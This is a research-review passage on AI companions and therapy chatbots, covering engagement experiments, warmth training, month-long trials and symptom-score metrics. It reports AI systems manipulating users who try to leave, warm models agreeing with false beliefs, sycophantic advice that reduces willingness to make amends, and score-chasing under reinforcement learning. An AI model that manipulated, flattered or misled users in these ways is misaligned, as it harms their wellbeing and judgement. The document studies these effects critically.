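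In an experiment on such replies, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Those who got a plain goodbye in reply sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those who heard that Jessie wanted to say one more thing sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Even those whom Jessie pretended to grab sent an average of 1.59 more messages.

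Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity but left enjoyment unchanged. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, which a system that counts messages would score as a success. One person had asked, "Are you threatening me?" In three-quarters of the conversations, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were being polite.

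In a last experiment, people read one of the replies and rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they would be to quit the app. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for the grab and 43 for "one more thing". Customer annoyance would therefore push a company to drop its clumsiest tactics but not its most effective one. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which describes the same research, adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less easily held by curiosity, but this protects only those who notice the manipulation.

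These experiments measured engagement among paid participants who had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes, so they can't show what a plea to stay does to someone after months of daily conversation. A mood score taken just after the goodbye would probably penalise the replies that made people angry, but it might not detect the "one more thing" reply, because that reply didn't change people's enjoyment.

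### Warmer models, more mistakes

A model can become less truthful even if nobody rewards it for users' reactions. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies. The training targeted only this style and used no measure of users' feelings, approval or engagement.

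The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of factual questions. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, with 8.6 on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

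Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. When a question included one, their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, and the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' replies were shorter, but that explained little of the gap. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as before, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

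One explanation is that models learn this from people, who often soften or withhold the truth to be kind. If so, a mood target could indirectly make a model less accurate. Tencent's RLVER training made its model far more empathetic, but nobody tested whether it also became less accurate. Sad users' mood scores also have the most room to rise. A man who is miserable about his rent and wrongly believes that his landlord can't evict him needs to hear that he is mistaken.

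The size of the effect in real products is uncertain. People may rarely mention their sadness and ask a factual question in the same message, and companies use more elaborate training than this. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. Warmth also doesn't have to lead to agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they don't yet know whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty.

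## Does an AI that lifts people's mood leave them better off?

A company might accept a few more factual errors from a warm model if the warmth left its users happier. To test this, researchers have to control the model's warmth and measure people before they start using it and again weeks later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did all of this in a trial from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a bond with its users and followed them for a month.

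### Five strengths of friendliness

The trial studied relationship-seeking AI, which behaves as if it wants a personal bond with the user. It jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, talks about itself and shows interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues could have instructed a model to act this way, but users can override such instructions. When simulated users asked instructed models to change their manner halfway through a chat, the models' relationship-seeking shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

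The researchers therefore changed the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. Using thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one businesslike, the researchers trained a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes businesslike replies more likely:

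steered state = original state + λ × vector

Each participant used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 its replies were cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as Meta had released it, and at 1 its replies did the most to encourage a bond. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model behaved as if it had a positive λ, about 0.28.

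In tests at settings slightly more extreme than the trial's, the model's sycophancy score also rose with warmth, from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

A sample of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them finished. Researchers randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a topic type (emotional and personal matters or UK policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Whether the model had memory made little difference to the results.

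Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questionnaires again about a month later. They came from the same pool as the people who chatted for a month, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Differences between the groups are therefore weaker evidence than differences between values of λ.

### A lift of 2.53 points

People in the emotional chats marked their mood on a grid before and after each chat. Those who talked to a warm model (λ above 0) finished 2.53 percentage points more positive than those who talked to a cold one (λ below 0), after adjusting for their mood beforehand.

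This advantage shrank over the month. The mood lift from the warm models fell by 0.12 points per session, while the lift from the cold models fell by 0.04, which could be due to chance. If both trends were steady, the gap narrowed from about 3.3 points in the first chat to about 1.8 in the last.

The warm models also lost much of their appeal. On a 0-to-100 scale, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first chat, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Participants never found the warm models noticeably more helpful. A company that chose between versions based on first chats would overestimate how much people would prefer the warm one a month later.

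Participants also filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the 23 questions into separate scores for emotional and social health. After four weeks, people with warm and cold models did not differ in emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10), which could easily be due to chance.

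The trial was large enough for these null results to make even a small effect of 0.2 unlikely. The man who is behind on his rent might feel slightly better after each of twenty chats with a warm model, but he shouldn't expect a better score on a depression questionnaire at the end.

The lack of a benefit is not evidence of harm, and the same intervals also make a sizeable average harm unlikely. The trial compared two kinds of chatbot, so it can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. It also doesn't settle how they affect people with clinical symptoms, whom other trials have studied using systems built for treatment.

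### Sadder to stop

Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants every Friday to rate their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 6.04 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. It rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all groups, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

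People miss their friends, so missing an AI isn't in itself a sign of trouble. Kirk and colleagues were concerned because other parts of the relationship were getting worse. Participants' feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week, and fell faster with warmer models.

At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single chat, although that comparison wasn't randomised. On average, participants said goodbye to warm and cold models at similar rates.

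Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern by checking whether each participant's liking for the AI and separation distress rose or fell over the month. In 23.0% of participants, liking fell while distress rose.

Roughly 25% of people who got a warm model came to want the AI more while liking it less, compared with roughly 21% of those who got a cold one. That is one extra person for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one. The difference was one in 11 between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

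The one-in-23 estimate is fairly fragile. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny drop in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to count someone as a case. The researchers also tested only for an increase in risk, which gave a p-value of 0.025. The more usual test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 0.05, the conventional limit for significance. Nobody assessed these people for addiction. Still, the comparison was randomised, and its result fits the average trends.

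People found the model most appealing, and became most attached to it, at a λ of about 0.5. The warmest model, with a λ of 1, put some people off. A company that tuned its model for appeal alone would therefore probably stop near 0.5, where attachment was also strongest.

### A month of feelings or a month of policy

Participants randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11. It could mean either that the emotional chats did harm or that the policy chats did good.

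People who spent the month chatting about policy ended with better emotional health than people who chatted only once, while those who spent it chatting about their feelings ended with about the same emotional health as the single-chat group. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional chats may have kept people from a benefit they could have had from something else, without making them worse off than before.

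This reading depends on the comparison that wasn't randomised. The paper also reports a gain of 0.09 from policy chats, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. That interval isn't centred on the estimate, so one of these figures is probably a misprint.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the 28-day trial of 981 people that Phang and colleagues summarised. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

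Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so these changes could be due to the season or a holiday.

The randomised comparisons showed small differences. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those who used either voice ended a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. People assigned personal topics ended a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The differences in loneliness were a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 1 to 4.

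Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison, because the chatbot's design affected how long people used it. People used the expressive voice version for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for the text version. If the extra minutes helped or harmed people, the adjusted comparison leaves out that effect.

In both trials, talking about personal matters led to a slightly worse result on one measure of wellbeing. The results on dependence seem to conflict, since emotional topics increased people's reliance on the AI only in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But Kirk and colleagues compared emotional topics with policy debates, whereas Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with whatever people chose to discuss. The two trials also used different questions.

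Heavy use had the clearest association with poor outcomes. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and compulsive use. But people chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these outcomes. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but not for later events, such as a break-up in the second week, that could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

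Phang and colleagues found a similar association among ordinary users, with a small group accounting for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. Average mood can rise even when the mood of such a group falls. For example, if 98 of 100 users gain 0.2 points of mood and the other two lose 5 points each, the average rises by about 0.1.

### Relief from loneliness

Experiments that measure loneliness straight after a chat give more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes on one of several activities. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to an AI companion and by 7.1 after talking to another participant. It rose by 4.9 points among people who sat and did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI and 46 to a person.

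In a further experiment with 1,381 people, a companion with a caring manner reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an unemotional assistant built on the same language model reduced it by 2.1. How much people felt heard largely explained the difference.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in which 314 people talked to an AI companion every day. Their loneliness was on average 5.9 points lower after a chat than before it. But a control group, which only answered the study's questions, also became less lonely over the week, and at least as quickly. The companion seems to have relieved people's loneliness each day, but the relief doesn't seem to have built up over the week.

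In a two-week study of loneliness at the University of British Columbia, reported in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily tasks: texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

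UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) says the students reported less negative mood after chatting with the bot, Sam, than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li's explanation is that a chatbot gives people support but never needs any back, so they don't get the feeling of mattering to someone.

The comparison may not have been quite fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. First-year students are also surrounded by possible friends, and the researchers acknowledge that an AI companion might do more for a housebound pensioner.

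### Advice and apologies

A person can feel better after a chat and then handle a problem worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattering advice affects people's willingness to mend a quarrel. In one experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them had a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest had one that didn't.

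People who got the endorsement rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Flattering advice reduced their willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other.

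Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for more advice. Whether the tone was friendly or neutral made no significant difference to their willingness to make amends. Disagreement from a warm adviser should therefore still have its effect.

The chatbot that didn't flatter people criticized what they had done, which may explain part of the gap by making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

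Willingness to apologise is also not always good. In the live chats, nobody had established that the participant was in the wrong. According to an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone later apologised.

### "It wasn't me"

Ordinary conversations contain some evidence of what people did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could weaken a person's judgement by encouraging false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values.

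Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. In some, Claude wrote complete messages for people to send to a partner or relative. A few users came back to say they regretted sending one, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

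Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with at least a moderate risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

In cases where the harm seemed to have happened, ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their own values by following Claude's advice or moral judgements, often with signs of regret. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer who relies on ratings will therefore learn about a message that ended a relationship if the user comes back, but probably won't learn about a delusion.

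This does not prove that people prefer to have their judgement weakened. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful reply. Some may have liked the reply because it was direct.

Thumbs ratings are also only one part of training, as OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o showed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into such behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change how often the behaviour occurred. The scores did not favour the behaviour, as users apparently did, but they did not correct the problem either.

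### What was measured, and when

| Study | Outcome | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Mood | Straight after each chat | Better with warm models than cold ones, by a shrinking margin |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional and social health | After four weeks | No detectable difference between warm and cold |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness at stopping | Weekly for four weeks | Higher with warm models |
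| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness | After four weeks | Small differences between designs; no group without a chatbot |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Loneliness | Straight after a chat | Lower than before the chat |
| Li | Loneliness | After two weeks | Chatbot no better than a journal |
| Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to make amends | Straight after advice | Lower after flattery |
| Sharma and colleagues | Users' ratings | Whenever users chose to rate | Higher where the user's judgement was at risk |

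The favourable results for mood and loneliness were measured minutes after a chat and the null results weeks later, so they don't contradict each other. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a developer who rewarded mood at the end of each chat would favour the warm model, but one who rewarded emotional health after a month would have no reason to prefer either model.

Longer follow-up alone would not catch the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, because a person can feel fine for months about a quarrel they never mended. Researchers would have to ask about the quarrel, or ask the other person. None of these trials checked whether, for example, two friends were speaking again or someone had paid off a debt, and none followed people for much more than a month.

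## What do symptom scores show about mental-health chatbots?

Researchers who test chatbots as treatments for depression or anxiety mostly use two questionnaires that therapists already give their patients, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. They seldom rely on a mood rating taken straight after a chat. Both questionnaires cover the past two weeks, so a brief lift in mood would hardly change the scores. But the scores still depend on people's own accounts of how they have been feeling, and health officials in England also use them to judge whether therapy services meet their targets.

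### Nine symptoms, two weeks

On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them: low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, unusual slowness or restlessness, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and the total is the sum. The GAD-7 covers seven symptoms of anxiety, such as worry that a person can't control, and is scored the same way, so its total runs from 0 to 21.

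Suppose the man who is behind on his rent sleeps badly nearly every night (3 points). He feels down, tired and distracted on more than half the days (2 each), and on several days he has little appetite and thinks of himself as a failure (1 each). His total is 11, which is moderate by the usual bands. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy* (Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow, 2023) lists those bands: 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe.

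England's public talking-therapy services count a patient as a clinical case if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7, according to *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025). The man's PHQ-9 score is just above the threshold for depression.

His score of 11 doesn't show why he sleeps badly. He would get the same score if he had paid his rent and was depressed for no reason he could name. Neither questionnaire asks about money, friends or safety at home, and researchers who want to know how well someone copes with daily life have to add another scale. Clark (2011), in *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders*, points out that even within anxiety, the GAD-7 leaves out phobic avoidance, compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts.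 Someone who never leaves the house because of a phobia could therefore score quite low.

### Therabot

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues ran the best-known trial of a chatbot built for treatment. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, uses a language model fine-tuned on therapy dialogues curated by experts. The 210 adults in the trial had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them either to a waiting list or to a group that could use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and without prompts for another four.

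Symptoms fell more among people using Therabot than among those on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders.

These percentages show how much the users changed, which is more than the chatbot's effect because some people on a waiting list improve too. If a user's PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 8 while a similar person on the waiting list goes from 16 to 13, Therabot accounts for 5 of the 8 points.

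The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that staff checked the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. The researchers warn that such systems can endanger people in a crisis if no clinician is watching.

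Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is a weak test, but a realistic one. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Without a therapy chatbot, many of them would get no treatment. However, anyone with a phone can also turn to a general chatbot that was not designed for therapy.

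### A therapy bot and plain ChatGPT

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups for three weeks. They asked 44 people to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, a therapy app that asks about a problem and then steers the user towards a small step that might improve it. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 only filled in the questionnaires. Only 17 people in the ChatMind group and 38 in the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions.

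| Outcome, compared with questionnaires only | ChatMind (*d*) | ChatGPT (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms (PHQ-9) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Anxiety symptoms (GAD-7) | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Severity and impairment from depression (ODSIS) | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | +0.12 | +0.20 |

Only the two PHQ-9 results, 2.67 points for ChatMind and 2.47 for ChatGPT, were statistically significant. Both are below the roughly 3.3 points that clinicians commonly take as the smallest change that matters.

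The ChatMind trial is too small to show that chatbots relieve symptoms without helping people to live better, though Kuta and colleagues suggest that symptoms may respond more than daily functioning. The 95% confidence interval for ChatMind's effect on wellbeing runs from −0.26 to 0.51, so it includes both a slight harm and a medium-sized benefit. The interval for impairment (−0.66 to 0.15) overlaps heavily with the one for the PHQ-9 (−0.84 to −0.11). Only the PHQ-9 result was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ.

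A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. Detecting an effect of 0.2 on wellbeing would therefore take about 400 people per group. Kuta and colleagues planned for a very large effect, 1.24, because they meant the trial as a pilot.

The difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 was 0.19 points in ChatMind's favour, but the interval runs from 2.59 points better for ChatMind to 2.20 points worse. The trial therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy bot, but it gives reason to doubt that ChatMind's special design accounts for most of its benefit.

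The participants weren't typical patients either. Nobody in psychiatric treatment could join, many already liked the idea of AI therapy, and the researchers recruited partly through a wellbeing app from ChatMind's parent company. Over a third of participants didn't complete the final questionnaire.

### Chatbot, group therapy or waiting list

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Students using the chatbot ended 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 anxiety scale than those in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. Their depression scores ended 1.99 points lower than those of the waiting-list group. Wellbeing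 and life satisfaction also improved, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between groups.

Beating group therapy sounds impressive. The averages behind the result are in Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which apparently covers 977 students from the same trial:

| Group | GAD-7 before and after | PHQ-9 before and after |
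|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.64 → 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 → 8.65 | 8.15 → 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 → 8.66 | 7.91 → 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among users of the chatbot, Kai, and rose by 1.18 points among students in group therapy, so more than half of the gap between them comes from the therapy group getting worse. A treatment that keeps people steady while others decline is still worth having, and the random assignment makes it likely that Kai did this. But the group therapy was a weak comparison, because it left students as anxious as a waiting list did. The therapy groups had about 20 members each and met once a week, whereas Kai was available at any hour through WhatsApp or iMessage.

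The chatbot could also have affected how students answered the questionnaires. It sent them morning affirmations, guided their evening reflections, and gave them weekly summaries of how their symptoms were changing. A student who has read that her anxiety is improving may remember the past two weeks more favorably. An improvement in her score could then reflect a real benefit, a change in how she answers, or both, and the questionnaires can't distinguish between these.

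Three months after the programme, the chatbot group still scored better than the waiting-list group, by 1.79 points on the PHQ-9 and about 2 points on the GAD-7. Its advantage over group therapy on depression was small enough to be due to chance. By then, 36% of the students had stopped answering.

The trial also shows how recovery rates can mislead without a comparison group. Among participants who began above the researchers' cut-off for post-traumatic stress, 58.3% of chatbot users ended below it, but so did 54.3% of people on the waiting list. People often enter a trial at a bad time, so many of those with high scores will have lower ones three months later regardless of treatment.

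### Hours, messages and bonds

Studies of chatbots often report engagement as well. On average, Therabot's users sent 260 messages and spent a little over six hours with it. Many studies also measure therapeutic alliance, the patient's sense of having a bond with the therapist and working with them towards shared goals. Therabot's average alliance score was 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to scores in ordinary outpatient therapy.

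People form such a bond quickly. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked for Wysa, surveyed 1,205 users of the Wysa chatbot within five days of installation and found an average alliance score of 3.64 (*Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*). Staff at a rival company surveyed users of their own product at a single point in time and reached a similar conclusion (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021, *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*).

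A high alliance score in the first week, however, is poor evidence that a chatbot treats depression, because a bond doesn't have to make anyone less depressed. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) randomly gave Wysa to some patients waiting for talking therapy in London. After 12 weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. Only 46 people finished the trial, a tenth of the planned number, so it could have missed a benefit or harm of about 3 points.

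Heavy use is just as hard to interpret. In the Israeli trial, students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more, and students who used it more improved more. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives standardised coefficients of 0.31 for alliance and use and −0.58 for use and symptoms. Their product, about −0.18, is the indirect association between alliance and symptoms. But the researchers didn't randomly assign students to feel a bond or send more messages, so students may have kept using the chatbot because they found it helpful.

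In the trial of ChatGPT by Fang and colleagues, the association was reversed, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier. The products and the people differed, so both findings may be right. Either way, developers can't assume that more hours of use indicate recovery. Companion apps can also increase the number of messages by sending pleas to users who are trying to leave, so engagement is a bad target even where it is reasonable to monitor.

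### How much of the effect is the comparison?

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) is a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the effect sizes from separate trials. It covered 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants and found an average effect of 0.30 on depression, anxiety and similar problems, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (Birk, Kochhar et al., 2026) cites a larger analysis of 39 chatbot trials that found a similar effect, between 0.28 and 0.31.

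A new chatbot's effect could differ widely from the average of 0.30. Zhang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of −0.85 to 1.67, which spans serious harm to a very large benefit. They found larger effects for chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support than for those that guided people through tasks. This result is tentative because there were so few trials, but it fits the worry that comforting people is the easiest way to improve a score. They excluded studies that measured only wellbeing or other positive feelings.

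These averages depend heavily on what the chatbot users are compared with. The best evidence on this comes from human-supported therapy. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 trials and found that therapy had an average effect of 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care. The difference of 0.32 is about as large as the average effect of chatbots.

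Most of the gap seems to come from people on waiting lists, who improved by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for people in usual care. Usual care can include real treatment, which probably explains some of the difference. People on a waiting list may also put off trying to change until their turn comes. In the Israeli trial, the students on the waiting list didn't improve at all on depression or anxiety, so the chatbot was compared with a group that was unusually easy to beat.

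Chatbot trials show a similar pattern. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a recent meta-analysis of trials with university students, reports an effect size of 0.41 for depression when the comparison group got little or nothing. It found no reliable advantage in the two comparisons where the other group also had a conversational program, but the interval was so wide (−0.58 to 0.91) that we can conclude very little from this result.

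Expectation can also inflate an effect. Someone who has just downloaded a treatment expects to feel better, which may improve their mood or bias their answers. Birk and colleagues discuss this as a possible "digital placebo effect". They describe two online trials in which some people got a purpose-built mental-health program and others got a collection of popular online content. Both groups found their material about equally credible, and their results differed by less than 0.15. Birk and colleagues also cite the similar results for ChatMind and ChatGPT. A free placebo that makes people less depressed has some value, but that improvement isn't evidence that a company's therapeutic technique works.

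Drug trials use blinding to guard against expectation, so patients don't know whether they have the real pill. People know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and in these trials they also score their own symptoms. Few people count the days they have a symptom, so a participant who feels grateful could, without lying, choose "several days" instead of "more than half the days" for three of the nine symptoms. That would lower their PHQ-9 score by 3 points, more than ChatMind's entire effect.

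It is unclear how much blinding matters in trials of chatbots. In the therapy trials, Cuijpers and colleagues found that the average effect fell from 0.77 to 0.62 when they kept only trials with a low risk of bias. They judged that risk by whether the people assessing the outcome knew who had received treatment, and by three other safeguards, so the drop can't all be attributed to blinding.

People who leave before the end can also make the average improvement look larger than it was. Clark describes a therapy service in Newham, in east London, that collected scores at every session and through a separate questionnaire at the end. Only 54% of patients had complete data on the questionnaire. The others had improved less than half as much, according to their session scores, which the service had for almost everyone. If, for example, the people who answered the questionnaire improved by 8 points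 and the rest by 4, a service relying on it would report 8 when the true average was about 6.

### From 11 to 9

England built its national therapy programme around such scores. The government announced the programme in 2007 and expected half of patients to recover. The programme, now called NHS Talking Therapies, still had a recovery target of 50% in 2024, rising to 53% by 2028–29 (Burke, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025, *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*).

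A patient counts as recovered if they start at or above the cut-off for depression or anxiety and finish below both. The man with the rent arrears starts at 11 on the PHQ-9. If he finishes at 9 with an anxiety score below 8, he counts as recovered. A woman who starts at 24 and finishes at 12 does not, although her score has halved and she may be able to get out of bed again.

The programme also has a rule for reliable change, meant to exclude movements so small that they could be measurement error. The PHQ-9 must fall by at least 6 points, or the GAD-7 by at least 4. Reliable recovery requires a patient to pass both tests. If anxiety stays low and unchanged throughout, the results are:

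| PHQ-9 score | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 → 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 24 → 12 | No | Yes | No |
| 15 → 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each rule therefore makes different patients attractive to a service. Wheeler and colleagues worked this out from the records of 7,064 patients treated by one English service between 2009 and 2012. Their version of the reliable-change rule was stricter than the current one because it required improvement on both questionnaires.

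| Depression at the start | Met the recovery rule | Met the reliable-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe | 22.9% | 40.6% |

A service that wants a high recovery rate has a reason to prefer mild cases and send severe ones elsewhere, while one that wants reliable change has a reason to do the opposite. Wheeler and colleagues add that this can happen without any manager planning it, as referrals and extra sessions gradually shift, through trial and improvement, towards the patients most likely to count as successes. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, by repeatedly trying things and favouring what raises the score.

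The recovery rule could also inflate a chatbot's results without any bad intent by its makers. ChatMind's average effect of 2.67 points would be too small to count as reliable change, but it would move someone who starts at 11 or 12 below the cut-off. A service could raise its recovery rate by offering such a chatbot to everyone just above the cut-off. In the London trial, Wysa collected PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores itself and sent data straight to patients' health records. This saves staff time, but if a service chose its chatbots by recovery rate, each chatbot would be collecting the scores used to judge it.

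### Who is in the count?

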